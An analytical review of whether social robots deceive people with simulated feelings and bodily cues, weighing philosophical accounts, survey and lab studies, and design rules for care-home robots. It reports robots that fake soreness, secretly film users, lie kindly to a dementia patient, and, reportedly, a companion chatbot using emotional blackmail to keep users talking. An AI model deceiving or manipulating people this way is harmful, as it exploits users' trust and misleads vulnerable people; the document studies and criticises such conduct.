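The second step is the most contentious, because many people would say that a dog's whimper expresses pain and a robot's doesn't, since the dog is a living animal with a brain. Danaher replies that treating biology as decisive is a prejudice. If what matters is how a brain functions rather than what it is made of, a machine might have a brain too. Danaher also describes people who lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave much like anyone else. Nobody dismisses their feelings as fake, and Danaher doubts that we would even if we found that such a person had no brain at all. Danaher thinks that, when in doubt, it is better to include too many beings in our moral concern than too few.

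The theory is about what people are justified in believing, and leaves open what is going on inside the robot. This creates a problem at the fourth step, because a justified belief can be false. A con artist may behave like a devoted friend for years without a slip, so the victim is justified in believing in the friendship but is still deceived. Similarly, if a robot has no feelings, its displays of feeling are inaccurate even if its behaviour would convince any reasonable person.

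The argument may also cover few present-day robots. Danaher says that painted eyes shouldn't convince you that a robot can see, and that you should check whether it can describe your clothes or follow you around the room with its gaze. A plush toy that only breathes, or an arm that slumps, would fail most such checks. Danaher answers that a robot showing only some signs of affection is unsophisticated rather than deceptive. That seems too generous if the robot's maker expects buyers to stop checking after the first sign.

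### Can behaviour alone show whether a display is deceptive?

Smids (2020) argues in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* that the best version of the theory relies on inference to the best explanation. In this version, people compare a robot's behaviour with a human's and also ask why the robot behaves that way. Musiał (2023) applies this criticism to deception in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* and concludes that Danaher's view leaves no way to tell when superficial state deception has occurred.

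Musiał imagines a person, A, who decides that B's love is fake because B won't marry. B does everything else that their culture expects of someone in love, and even passes lie-detector tests and brain scans. If they marry and B then becomes less attentive, A might still believe that the love is now real. If they separate, B might treat a new partner, C, exactly as B treated A, again without marrying, and C might believe the love is real. A and C see the same behaviour but reach opposite conclusions, which Musiał attributes to how each of them explains it.

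The example is not decisive, since A and C may mean different things by "love". A slumping robot is a better example, because a resident who visits for five minutes can't tell whether the slump is set by a timer or signals a low battery.

Danaher could reply that the difference would show up eventually, when the robot with the timer slumped on a full battery, and this is a fair answer to the claim that the theory can never detect deception. Danaher's test would also detect a robot that claimed to feel affection while acting against its owner's interests. But to call a slump on a full battery "inconsistent", you must already have decided that a slump should mean low charge, and you can't learn that from the behaviour alone. So Musiał is right that the test needs an interpretation, but wrong to suggest that it is useless.

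According to Musiał, Danaher now accepts that what goes on inside a robot matters and that people may infer the best explanation of its behaviour, but still holds that behaviour is sufficient evidence. Danaher also counts some internal activity, such as observable brain activity, as behaviour. If a software timer counted too, someone applying the theory could identify the timed slump at once, but studying behaviour would then be hard to distinguish from looking inside the robot.

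Musiał proposes judging whether a robot's behaviour is genuine by comparing explanations. If the best explanation of the robot's behaviour is roughly the same as the best explanation of a person's, and we consider the person's behaviour genuine, we should either accept the robot's as genuine too or reconsider the person's. The evidence may include how the robot works and what its designers intended. Musiał admits that this abstract frame doesn't establish which explanation is best. For today's robots that is often a small drawback, because an engineer can look up what triggers a display such as a slump.

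### Why Danaher calls hidden state deception betrayal

Danaher takes a much harsher view of the robot that looks away while its camera records. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin and thick relations. Thin relations, such as buying something in a shop, involve few duties beyond the contract. Thick relations, such as friendship and family, involve a shared history, a sense of belonging and duties of loyalty. Betrayal is whatever dissolves the "glue" of a thick relation, and it typically involves a third party, as in an affair.

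Companies sell some robots as companions, and owners may come to share a history with them. Danaher concludes that such robots can have thick relations with their owners. If one of them secretly records its owner for a company, the recording is a betrayal, with the company as the third party. Neither an appeal to the greater good nor a clause in the user agreement could easily excuse it.

Danaher acknowledges that this argument depends on the earlier one. If a robot's friendliness were just a trick, there would be no real friendship to betray. But someone who rejects ethical behaviourism can still explain what is wrong with the hidden camera. Lawyers owe their clients loyalty without being their friends. Danaher accepts that a similar duty could apply to robots or the companies behind them, though he notes that such duties now cover only a narrow range of professional relationships. A company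 that encourages a lonely person to confide in its robot and then exploits what they say has wronged that person even if the friendship was imaginary.

Sætra objects that the two kinds of deception are hard to separate. A robot that fakes empathy conceals its lack of empathy, and one that holds its chin and pretends to ponder conceals that it already has the answer. The pondering example is stronger because the robot hides a speed it really has. The empathy example would make all deception hidden state deception, since every false signal conceals the truth it contradicts. There is still a practical difference between a robot that fakes empathy when a user cries and one that films the user.

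### The case for calling it deception

Sherry Turkle, who has studied how children and older people relate to robots, thinks that robots with simulated emotions cheat their users. According to Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, Turkle argues that these machines press our "Darwinian buttons", for example by triggering a child's instinct to nurture. Users then feel they are in a relationship of mutual love and care, when they are alone. Turkle grants that simulated thinking may be thinking, but insists that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love".

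Sven Nyholm's criticism of Danaher, which Musiał summarises, helps explain why this might matter. Behaviour gives us reason to believe that someone is our friend, but what we value in a friend is the attitude behind the behaviour. Most people who learned that a friend of ten years had been paid to like them would feel that they had lost something, even though nothing about those ten years had changed. On Turkle's view, a robot's owner is in a similar position from the start.

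The comparison applies only to owners who believe the robot cares. Most participants in the George experiments disagreed that a robot could feel pain, and people who talked to an attentive Furhat still felt distant from it. These studies used brief encounters or written stories, though, and Turkle worries most about children, older people and lasting relationships.

Bakir and McStay (2024), in *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?*, describe a further worry, raised by Mlonyeni, about AI companions that learn to mirror their user's emotions. The user may think that someone else shares their anger or hurt, when the companion is only reflecting it back. This could mislead even a user who knows that the machine feels nothing, because the companion's response might still seem like an independent opinion.

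Sharkey and Sharkey argue that deception doesn't require intent. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly because it looks like the inedible monarch, though the viceroy doesn't intend to mislead them. Care homes give baby dolls to some people with dementia, who may come to believe that the doll is a real baby, try to feed it and even give up their bed for it. The dolls' makers only meant to produce a children's toy. In the same way, a person who believes that a robot loves them is deceived, whatever its designers intended.

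This definition is broad. It covers the viceroy butterfly, whose markings exist because they fool birds, but also a toy doll, which isn't made to fool anyone, and even a shop mannequin that a short-sighted customer asks for directions. Sharkey and Sharkey can accept this because they don't think all deception is wrong, only deception that harms individuals or society. Sorell and Draper think deception is wrong only when deceivers manipulate someone for their own benefit. If a well-meaning company's robot deceives people and does foreseeable damage, the deception is wrong on the first view but not on the second.

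Some of that damage comes from thinking that a robot cares. An older person might neglect friends in favour of the robot, or relatives might visit her less because they think it is keeping her company. In the second case, the relatives' false belief harms her. Other harms come from overestimating what a robot understands. Someone might leave a child with a robot that can't tell whether the child has picked up scissors to use in a craft project or to poke into a toaster. Sharkey and Sharkey hold developers and sellers partly responsible if they should have foreseen such harm, even if they didn't intend it. They put less blame on users, who may have little choice about responding to a needy robot.

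### What if people are only playing along?

Damiano and Dumouchel think Turkle's criticism relies on the outdated view that an emotional display is honest only if it matches a private feeling. As Danaher summarises their alternative, emotions help people and animals coordinate with each other, and a robot's emotional cues can do the same. A cue is "true" to the extent that it helps the two parties coordinate. People respond to such cues immediately, without first working out what the robot feels. Damiano and Dumouchel conclude that applying anthropomorphism in this way "does not require any false beliefs".

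*The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* supports the idea that the response and the belief are separate. It notes that a person may treat the same thing as humanlike at one moment and as an object the next, without learning anything new about it. However, a response that doesn't require a false belief may still produce one. The coordination test also doesn't excuse every cue. A robot that slumps on a timer, regardless of its battery level, fails the test even if a resident responds by fetching the charger.

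A different defence draws on Clark and Fischer's view that robots depict characters. They say that people keep track of three things: the physical machine, the machine as a depiction, and the scene they are meant to imagine. They describe a serving robot called Smooth that said "Cheers!" to a woman who had taken a glass of water from it. She said "Cheers" back and raised her glass, although the robot had no arms to raise one. A moment later she turned to her friends and talked in Danish, which would have been rude if the robot had been a person. She seems to have joined in a pretence and then stepped out of it. If users know they are pretending, a robot's tears deceive them no more than an actor's do.

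Rueben (2023) suspects that people may not be fully aware of what they are doing. If so, they may not be able to say reliably whether they were pretending. Young children and people with dementia may not be pretending at all. The defence that users are pretending also covers only what they imagine about the robot's character. Going along with a robot's sadness doesn't mean agreeing to be misled about where its camera is pointing.

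Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares such technology to stage magic. He argues that designers, machines and users create the illusion together, so "deception" is the wrong word, and that it is better to ask whether the performance is good and what its consequences are. Sharkey and Sharkey agree that people who know about robots can enjoy the trick, but point out that very young or cognitively impaired users may not know there is a trick.

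Bakir and McStay take a middle position based on consent. They think it can be acceptable for a machine to read people's emotions and respond as if it had empathy, as long as this serves the user and doesn't hide other interests. They object when a machine goes to lengths to suggest fellow-feeling or mutual care.

Sætra thinks that even willing users may be partly deceived. Someone is fully deceived if they believe a robot is a person or an animal, and partly deceived if they know it is a machine but can't help reacting as if it were alive. The people who left Nao on because they felt sorry for it might have been partly deceived.

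It is odd to call this deception if nobody believes anything false, since a horror film also makes people jump when they know they are safe. Sætra would reply that cinemagoers expect to be fooled, whereas people normally expect social signals to be honest. The setting therefore matters, because a patient might have reason to feel misled by a robot's sob at the bedside, while a theatre audience would not if the robot gave the same sob on stage.

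### Dishonest anthropomorphism

In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, Leong and Selinger (2019) built on work by Kaminski and colleagues. They sorted dishonest anthropomorphism into basic types and identified the harms these can cause, to help engineers and regulators protect consumers. They drew on ideas about perception and prediction, and on boundary management theory, which concerns how people control what others can find out about them.

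According to Danaher, their central concern is that humanlike features trigger automatic expectations. A person who sees a face expects human limits, such as being unable to see in the dark. A robot with an infrared camera can violate that expectation without the person noticing, so the person takes no precautions. Pelican Crossing's *Block that metaphor* (2018), which discusses a draft of their work, adds that the danger comes less from a robot acting on its own than from a manufacturer gaining a presence in people's homes.

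This approach has the advantage of focusing on what a person would have done differently if the robot's appearance had been accurate. They might have closed a door or kept quiet. Danaher objects that the term does not distinguish superficial from hidden state deception, so a robot with a fake smile seems as bad as one with a concealed microphone. The objection is reasonable, but the two often work together, because people are more likely to talk freely near a robot with a concealed microphone if the robot smiles at them.

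### Could deceptive robots damage trust between people?

Most of these arguments concern the person using the robot, but Sætra also worries about the effect on everyone else. Human cooperation depends on people expecting each other's signals to be truthful, and robots exploit that expectation. In *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI*, Sætra (2020) had already called social robots parasitic on social responses that evolved for dealing with other people.

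Sætra suggests two ways the damage could spread. People who trust and are let down may become less willing to trust again, including to trust other people. Over a much longer period, people less sensitive to social cues might gain an advantage because they are harder to fool, so later generations would be less trusting.

It is plausible that people learn to disregard a robot's signals, as the first mechanism assumes. Players in the search-and-rescue game learned to ignore a robot's messages after about two rounds, but nothing in that game suggests that they then trusted people less. Most of us have learned that advertisements exaggerate without concluding that our friends do. Sætra offers no direct evidence that distrust of robots spreads to people and calls for research on it. The evolutionary mechanism would take many generations, if it happened at all, so it has little bearing on how to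 design a robot now.

### Four displays in a care home

These philosophers were not writing about slumping care-home robots, so the verdicts below are extrapolations from their arguments.

A plush robot that breathes steadily is the weakest case for a charge of deception. A resident who knows it is a robot can enjoy the feeling without believing anything false, as Damiano and Dumouchel would say, or can treat it as a depiction of a sleeping animal. Sætra might call the resident's relaxation partial deception, but it doesn't seem to leave anyone worse off. If a resident with dementia thought the robot was alive, Sharkey and Sharkey would call that deception, and whether it was wrong would depend on its effects. Comfort would count in its favour, but it would count against it if the resident refused to go to dinner because the animal needed company.

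The objections to a robot that slumps on a timer are much stronger, even from philosophers who are relaxed about simulated feelings. The slump doesn't help residents coordinate with the robot, and the timer is the best explanation for it. It might even fail Danaher's test, because a robot that droops and then carries trays at full speed without recharging behaves inconsistently. Danaher's definition also requires an ulterior end, such as getting residents to do some of the robot's work. Clark and Fischer's account of pretence would excuse the slump if everyone took it as part of the character. But they also raise the problem of a robot that stops moving and leaves people wondering whether the character has fallen asleep or the battery has died. A resident needs to know which has happened to decide whether to fetch the charger.

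**A robot that slumps when its battery is low** shows the resident something true about the machine, so most of the objections to the timer no longer apply. Turkle's still would, because the slump invites the resident to look after something that can't be grateful. Being accurate about the battery also doesn't make the slump accurate about feelings. Sharkey and Sharkey would probably agree that a resident who thinks the robot feels tired is deceived, but they might find little harm in the deception.

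On nearly every position, it is wrong for a robot to look away while its camera records, but the reasons differ. Danaher would call it betrayal if the robot was a companion. Leong and Selinger would say that it leads the resident to drop their usual precautions, and the pretence Clark and Fischer describe doesn't extend to the camera.

The definitions lead to different conclusions if nobody planned the combination. For example, one team might have added the glance to make the robot polite, and another might have added the camera to detect falls. Nobody has deceived the resident under Carson's definition, because nobody intended the false belief. Under Sharkey and Sharkey's definition, the resident is deceived anyway, and the company should have foreseen it. Isaac and Bridewell might excuse the recording because it serves a good end. But the camera would detect falls just as well if the staff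 told residents it was always on, and residents who remembered being told could then decide where to get undressed.

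## Which displays do ordinary people judge deceptive?

Philosophers disagree about whether a robot that acts tired deceives anyone. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked the public about a similar case. They recruited 507 adults online and gave each person one of three short stories, written to match Danaher's three kinds of deception. They kept 498 participants after removing incomplete or irrelevant responses.

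In the story about a superficial state, researchers place a robot in a home goods store to see how the staff adjust to it. It chats with them to build bonds, although readers learn that it can't have feelings. While helping a worker, Anita, carry a large couch, it says "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow" and complains about the pay. Anita is concerned, tells it to stop and asks another worker to take over.

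In the external state story, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks a robot assistant when her husband will be home. The robot tells her he will be home soon, although he died about three years ago. In the hidden state story, a guest called Alex rents a house in an area with recent robberies, and its cleaning robot secretly films Alex.

| | Sore robot | Kind lie to Maria | Secret filming |
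|---|---|---|---|
| Number of readers | 166 | 169 | 161 |
| Called it deceptive | 92 (55%) | 93 (55%) | 117 (73%) |
| Said it was not deceptive | 36 (22%) | 38 (22%) | 12 (7%) |
| Were not sure | 38 (23%) | 38 (22%) | 32 (20%) |
| Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 60.4 | 62.4 | 78.3 |
| Average approval (−100 to +100) | −39.3 | +22.7 | −74.6 |

The groups add up to 496, two short of the reported 498. Slightly more than half of the readers called the sore robot deceptive. With a sample of this size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 48% to 63%, so it may not be a majority. Readers also varied widely in how much they approved of the robot's behaviour, with a standard deviation of 56.8. (Rosero and colleagues give 33.3 at one point in their text, but that is the figure for the deceptiveness ratings.)

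### What do people mean by "deceptive"?

The oddest result is that 38 readers said the robot's plainly false statement to Maria was not deceptive, and another 38 were unsure. Some may consider only harmful lies deceptive. Others may think that a machine can't deceive, since 14 readers of this story mentioned the robot's programming or its inability to deceive when asked to justify what it did, as did 46 readers of the story about the sore robot. The 36 people who said the sore robot was not deceptive therefore did not necessarily think its complaint was honest.

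People also distinguished between whether a display was deceptive and whether it was wrong. They rated the sore robot and the kind lie to Maria as about equally deceptive, but their average approval of the two differed by 62 points, or roughly one standard deviation. Of 169 readers, 98 justified the lie by saying it spared Maria's feelings or prevented harm, and only 10 said nothing could justify it. For the sore robot, 44 readers mentioned bonding with co-workers, but 38 said its behaviour was unjustifiable.

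Rosero and colleagues predicted that more people would be unsure about the sore robot than about the other two, because experts disagree about simulated feelings. The differences were small and not significant, so they suggest that the issue may divide the public less than it divides researchers. But the number of unsure people is a poor measure of division. If half the public were certain that the robot was deceptive and the other half were certain that it wasn't, nobody would be unsure, but the public would be evenly divided. Participants in this study still disagreed substantially, splitting 92 to 36.

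### Three stories that differ in too many ways

Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, so the results can't show how people judge the three kinds in general. The stories also differ in setting and consequences. The lie, told in a patient's home, spares Maria grief. The filming in the holiday rental invades Alex's privacy and presumably benefits the owner. The robot's complaint in the shop leaves another worker carrying a couch.

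Rosero and colleagues suggest that readers may have found the robot manipulative because a person ended up doing its work for a false reason. If the robot had made the same remark but kept working, some readers might have taken it as a joke.

A better test would keep Anita and the couch and change one thing at a time. Two versions could differ only in whether the robot's motors were really overheating when it said they were. Others could vary whether a colleague had to step in. Rosero and colleagues recommend something similar, with story templates that researchers could adapt to each kind of deception.

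The robot in the story also *says* it will be sore, whereas a simulated bodily cue would show soreness, for instance with a wince or a slump. People might judge a slump more leniently because it isn't a false statement, or more harshly if it seemed like a calculated performance.

### How often do researchers study bodily cues as deception?

Ordinary people rarely judge robots' displays deceptive, according to *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a systematic review by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025) (HRI is human-robot interaction). The team searched two databases for research on robots and deception, found 439 records and kept 16 studies, published between 2010 and 2023. In most of these studies, the robot lied, cheated at a game or misled people about where it was moving.

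In five of the 16 studies, the robot displayed an emotion through its face, body or tone of voice. One used lopsided smiles. In another, the robot made a happy, surprised gesture even when people had answered wrongly. In a third, the robot's cheerful or sad voice sometimes contradicted its words. The other two reported on the same 14 older people, ten of whom met an expressive Pepper robot. The five studies had 192 participants between them. None of the 16 tested displays of breathing, fatigue or pain.

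This count omits much relevant research because Esposito and colleagues included only studies that explicitly described the robot's behaviour as deceptive. The experiments on breathing robots and on iCub's imaginary captchas would not qualify unless the researchers had used that word. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether a fake bodily state affects people, but very little on whether they feel deceived when they learn it was fake.

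Two of the reviewed experiments offer hints. In one, 73 students played rock-paper-scissors with a robot that sometimes cheated. They tended to describe it as deliberate cheating when the robot changed its hand after seeing theirs, but were more likely to call it a mistake when the robot announced the wrong result. People might likewise think a fake slump more deliberate than a false remark about being sore, although slumping, unlike changing its hand, wouldn't help the robot win a game.

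In the other experiment, a robot moved more slowly than it could and then suddenly sped up, which left the 20 participants feeling outwitted. A care-home robot that moved as if exhausted and then hurried off might provoke the same reaction, but only in people who saw it hurry.

### Do people judge a robot in the room differently?

In *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception*, Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2021) asked people about a robot they had just met. Ninety-two participants did an exercise session led by the robot, Pepper, and could stop whenever they liked. Pepper told one group that it was pleased to meet them and excited to work with them. It claimed to share another group's preferences, such as whether it is better to exercise alone. People in both groups did more repetitions than those who heard only neutral talk from Pepper.

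The researchers then explained why such behaviour might count as deceptive and asked participants what they thought. According to Esposito and colleagues' summary, most people said that the robot was either not deceptive or deceptive but acceptable. Those who said it was not deceptive often explained that it was a machine. People were more certain that the robot was deceptive when it claimed to share their preferences than when it claimed to have feelings.

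These participants were much more forgiving than the readers of the couch story, perhaps because Pepper's friendliness helped people exercise, while the sore robot's complaint made work for somebody else. Meeting the robot seems a less likely explanation, because Winkle and colleagues also showed videos of an actor exercising with three versions of Pepper to 121 people who had not met it, and the vast majority concluded that none of the three was deceptive.

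There is weak evidence that meeting a robot affects how people respond to its deception. Esposito and colleagues describe a study in which 24 students were more accepting of deception by the robot they had just played with than by robots in general. In a driving simulation, 45% of people who met a robot in person went along with its lie about police on the road, compared with 31% of those who took part online. Only 20 people took part in person, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

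A person who reads about Anita has time to think and already knows that the robot feels nothing, while someone holding the other end of the couch has to react at once. They might take the weight without thinking about deception, then feel foolish when a colleague points out that robots don't get sore. To compare these reactions, researchers could have people carry furniture with a robot that complains, record who takes over, and ask afterwards whether the robot had deceived them. Other people could read a description of the same events and answer the same question.

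No experiment of this kind seems to have appeared yet. The closest recent work with a live robot is *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), in which a robot playfully tricked people as it handed them an object. People enjoyed the tricks and recognised them as deceptive, but rated the robot as less reliable and had less moral trust in it. However, the tricks were movements that did not suggest any feeling or bodily state.

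Esposito, Rossi and colleagues propose in *RoboLeaks* to test whether a robot that lies should also "leak" signs of lying, as a nervous person might. They plan to try this with students in a problem-solving game, but have not reported results. The robot would not be nervous, so fidgeting would mislead students about its feelings. But if it fidgeted only when lying, an attentive student could learn when to doubt it.

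### Eight sessions with an expressive Pepper

A series of studies by Anouk van Maris at the University of the West of England tested bodily displays of emotion more directly. In *Ethical Considerations of (Contextually) Affective Robot Behaviour*, by van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 48 students heard Pepper tell a cheerful or sombre story about polar bear cubs, with an expression that either matched the story or stayed neutral. Pepper's expression had no significant effect on the students' mood or on their perception or acceptance of the robot.

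The displays may have been too subtle to matter. In an online survey, 161 people had told happy, sad and neutral Peppers apart in short video clips. In person, the students did not rate the happy Pepper as significantly happier than the neutral one (p = 0.52). The story's content did affect how happy they thought the robot was.

The main study, *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020), recruited 17 residents of two retirement villages and analysed data from 14 of them, aged 61 to 90. Each resident had eight sessions over four weeks, in which Pepper talked for five to eight minutes about the wonders of the ancient and modern world. A hidden experimenter prompted the robot to continue at the right moments.

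Ten of the residents had four sessions with an expressive Pepper and four with a neutral one, in varying order. The expressive version raised its chin, spoke faster and at a higher pitch, and made larger arm movements to show happiness, and did the opposite to show sadness. The other four residents met only the neutral version.

The researchers measured emotional deception indirectly, for example by whether people saw the robot as more of a social being when it was expressive. The ten participants who met both the expressive and neutral versions rated the robot higher on this scale than the four who met only the neutral one (p = 0.046). But there were 13 scales, and if they were independent and expressiveness had no effect, there would still be about a 49% chance of at least one significant result. When the ten rated the two versions separately, their ratings did not differ significantly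 on any scale, including trust.

Attachment to Pepper was mostly low to medium and did not change significantly over time. Two people were highly attached at the first measurement, after four sessions, and remained so. Both were among the ten of 14 participants who met the expressive version. Even if expressiveness made no difference, there would be about a 49% chance (10/14 × 9/13) that both came from that group.

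At the end, the researchers defined emotional deception as displaying emotions that might give users a wrong idea of the robot's abilities, then asked whether Pepper had been deceptive in this way. Three of the 14 participants said yes, all from the ten who had seen the expressive version. All three found the deception acceptable because Pepper would have seemed too machinelike without it. Most of the others didn't consider Pepper deceptive, and one explained, "I realize it is a machine, therefore I do not find it deceptive".

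The two participants who were highly attached to Pepper were among the three who called it deceptive. Van Maris and colleagues suggest that more attached people are more likely to be deceived. However, these two recognised that the emotions were a display, at least once the researchers raised the idea, and still felt attached. This is anecdotal, since it involves only two people, but it fits the evidence that people can feel sorry for a robot they know is a machine.

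*A New Perspective on Robot Ethics through Investigating Human–Robot Interactions* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2021) also examined video, voice and heart-rate data from the same 14 people and found no consistent effect of Pepper's expressions. On video, participants mostly reacted to the content, for instance by laughing at their own bad guesses about the length of the Great Wall of China. The researchers conclude that adequate tools for measuring the ethical impact of such robots do not yet exist. Van Maris's doctoral thesis, *Ethical Implications of Artificial Expression of Emotion by Social Robots* (2021), concludes that emotional deception and attachment may have occurred but had little impact on users. This conclusion is reasonable for a mildly expressive robot that gives short history lessons, but it is weak evidence about robots that whimper or beg.

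### Whom do people blame?

Rosero and colleagues asked readers whether anyone besides the robot had behaved deceptively. In the story about secret filming, 129 of 161 named someone else, usually the owner or manager of the house. In the story about the sore robot, 123 of 166 named nobody else, 21 named its programmer or creator, and 17 named Anita or the other workers.

Only one reader named the researchers, who had put the robot in the store. Sætra, who holds that people use robots to deceive each other, would probably have considered them first. Perhaps readers blamed the owner of the house because an owner has an obvious reason to film guests, whereas it's unclear what anyone gains from a robot that complains of soreness. The wording may also have mattered, since a reader could think the programmer was careless, and so partly to blame, without thinking the programmer had deceived anyone.

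Many readers pointed out that someone had programmed the sore robot, but 62% of them still named no other deceiver. Rosero and colleagues worry that people can avoid blame by acting through a machine. They cite an experiment in which students received harsh feedback while studying. The students placed less blame on an AI agent they thought was preprogrammed than on an avatar they thought a person was controlling live.

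A simulated mental state might reduce blame further. In the largest study in the review by Esposito and colleagues, 1,565 participants blamed a robot less for a moral decision when it justified the decision by referring to its own mental states. A manufacturer could therefore make a robot refer to mental states it doesn't have to reduce blame for the effects of another false display.

Users may also blame themselves when a robot misleads them. The older people in van Maris's study could hear Pepper but had trouble making out its words until the team added subtitles on its chest screen, and they blamed themselves rather than the technology. A resident who gets up to help a robot that only looked tired might likewise feel silly and say nothing, so a manufacturer that waited for complaints might never learn that its robot was misleading people.

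### Do the findings apply to children and people with dementia?

Rosero and colleagues surveyed only adults, whose average age was 37. Participants' approval of the lie to Maria therefore shows what other people think about lying to someone with Alzheimer's disease, not what Maria would have wanted or whether she would believe a robot that said it was sore.

In the longer study with Pepper, van Maris and colleagues excluded two people who scored below 15 out of 30 on a cognitive test, and everyone else who took the test scored at least 26. Thirteen participants were married or in a relationship and said they were not lonely. The sample therefore included few, if any, of the people critics worry about most. The researchers cite another study, with a different robot and different activities, in which people with mild cognitive impairment gave higher ratings on nearly all the comparable measures.

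Children may have different misunderstandings. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which discusses the use of a Nao robot with autistic children, argues that false signs of inner states are usually less worrying than hidden abilities, but that over many sessions such signs could lead a child to believe a real relationship is forming. This concern is plausible, but the paper has no data on what children believe.

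Asking young children or people with advanced dementia whether a robot is deceptive would not establish whether it deceives them. To answer yes, a person has to know that the robot lacks the state it displays. Someone who is completely taken in will answer no, and so will someone who sees only a machine. An interviewer can usually tell these two people apart by asking why, but a young child or a person with advanced dementia may not be able to explain.

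It would be more useful to ask people what they expect the robot to do or feel. A researcher could ask children whether Pepper will be sad if nobody comes tomorrow, or whether it would notice if they were hurt. Half of the children could meet an expressive Pepper and half a still one. If 60% of the first group and 55% of the second expected the robot to be sad, many children would seriously misunderstand Pepper, but its expressions would explain little of the misunderstanding.

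For people who can't answer even simple questions, researchers would have to rely on behaviour, such as whether a resident gives up a chair for the robot or won't leave the robot to go to dinner. They would also need to repeat the observations, because a person with dementia may know in the morning that the robot is a machine and worry about it in the evening.

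## What design rules follow, and what does the law require?

Designers have to decide whether a robot should slump or whimper long before anyone knows how people with dementia will understand these cues. The experiments and arguments so far support six rules for that decision. Nobody has tested the rules as a set, and some of them conflict.

### Tie the cue to a condition of the machine

A cue that follows the robot's actual condition, such as a slump at low battery, lets people help when the robot needs it. The best evidence for designing cues this way comes from the robot arm that acted out its failed lift. That motion made the arm's goal clear to many more people than a less informative motion did.

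An accurate cue can still prompt the wrong action, so designers should write down what users will probably do when they see it and check whether that would help. For example, when a robot slumps to show that its battery is low, a user may plug it in, but may instead needlessly take over jobs it could still do.

Cues linked to a robot's actual state need upkeep. Battery gauges become less accurate with age, so a slump that signals low charge can become false even if the animation hasn't changed. A robot that moves only to signal its state will also stand still for much of the day, which may make it seem less alive, as it did with MOFU. It seems reasonable not to require this link for cues that nobody acts on, such as the slow breathing of a plush toy on someone's lap.

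### Show where the sensors are and when they record

A robot's eyes can mislead people about where its camera is and whether it is recording, and they don't show who can see the pictures. People who want privacy need to know all three. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) warn in *All Too Human?*, a review of the risks of humanlike AI, that people who feel safe with such a system may give personal data to a company without meaning to, and may be unable to take it back.

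A designer could put the camera in the robot's eyes or mark its real position. Wiring an indicator light into the camera's power supply would prevent the camera from running with the light off. A shutter is better still, because people can see for themselves that it is closed. There is little evidence on how well such signals work in practice, because the large survey of privacy signals tested only written descriptions.

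A closed shutter also disables a fall detector, and people stop noticing a light that is always on. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) call the same problem with AI notices "banner blindness". A light that changes when the robot starts sending video out of the house might hold people's attention longer.

### Keep expressiveness in step with reliability

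If a robot seems more capable than it is, people may go on trusting it when it fails. *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022) reports two experiments that suggest how this could happen. Faulty behaviour made no significant difference to people's trust in the first experiment, where the robot talked (p = 0.179), but reduced it in the second, where the robot did not talk (p < 0.05). People also rated the talking robot as more alive, likeable and intelligent, whether or not it was faulty.

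People who lose trust in a faulty robot are reacting correctly, so speech that prevents this loss makes their trust less accurate, even though the title presents it as a way to protect trust. The evidence that speech has this effect is limited, because a significant result in one experiment but not in the other doesn't show that speech caused the difference. In the experiment with the expressive Pepper, errors damaged trust in both versions of the robot, which is evidence against this effect.

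Carli and Najjar (2021), in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, question whether designers should try to raise trust at all. They want designers to find the minimum trust people need to use a robot effectively, and to avoid "over-design" beyond that. They would also focus more on trustworthiness, a property of the machine, than on trust, a state of the user's mind.

The advice about trustworthiness is sound, but minimum trust can fall short of calibrated trust, which matches the robot's actual reliability. Suppose a robot fetches the right item 90% of the time, and residents leave the job to it when they rate its chances above their own. A resident who would succeed 70% of the time only needs to rate the robot at 71% to let it do the job. If the design keeps everyone's estimate at 71%, a resident who would succeed 80% of the time will keep doing the job alone and succeed less often than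 the robot would. Telling both residents the robot's true success rate would serve them better.

Reliability also varies by task. A robot may carry trays well but follow conversation badly, so a designer could let it nod only when its software has understood the words. People with slurred speech would then get the fewest nods. That would be accurate but discouraging, so the robot should ask them to repeat themselves instead of going still.

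### Do not use distress to sell, to keep people or to get data

The shaking experiment suggests that many people will put up with boredom to stop a robot whimpering. According to Akbulut and colleagues, people who believe a machine's expressed needs are genuine may feel guilty when they can't meet them. They may then give up time and money for needs that aren't real, or feel compelled to keep checking on the machine.

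*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, by Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, describes an experiment in which a Nao robot tried to influence people's estimates of the number of jelly beans in a jar. Telling people that using its guess would make the robot happy influenced them significantly more than telling them that its vision system had counted the beans. This is bad for calibration, because only the count is evidence of how many beans there are. Babel and colleagues also report that the companion chatbot Replika has used emotional blackmail to keep people talking.

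The rule has a drawback in cases where guilt might do some good. Babel and colleagues think that a robot might, in extreme cases, tell a chemotherapy patient who resists taking medicine, "I'll be very upset if you don't." This might work once, but a patient who sees through it may also start to doubt the robot's accurate reminders. The robot could instead say something true, such as that the patient's doctor wants to know about missed doses.

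### Say that the robot is a machine

Designers can try to correct a false impression by telling users what the robot lacks. Van Straten and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, with 144 children aged eight and nine who met a Nao robot. Children who learned that the robot lacked capacities such as emotions and self-consciousness saw it as less alive and less humanlike and trusted it less than the other children did, but felt about as close to it.

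Whether the lower trust was more accurate depends on how much trust the robot deserved. The result for closeness suggests that attachment doesn't depend on believing a robot has feelings. The two older people who called Pepper's emotions deceptive but were highly attached to it fit the same pattern.

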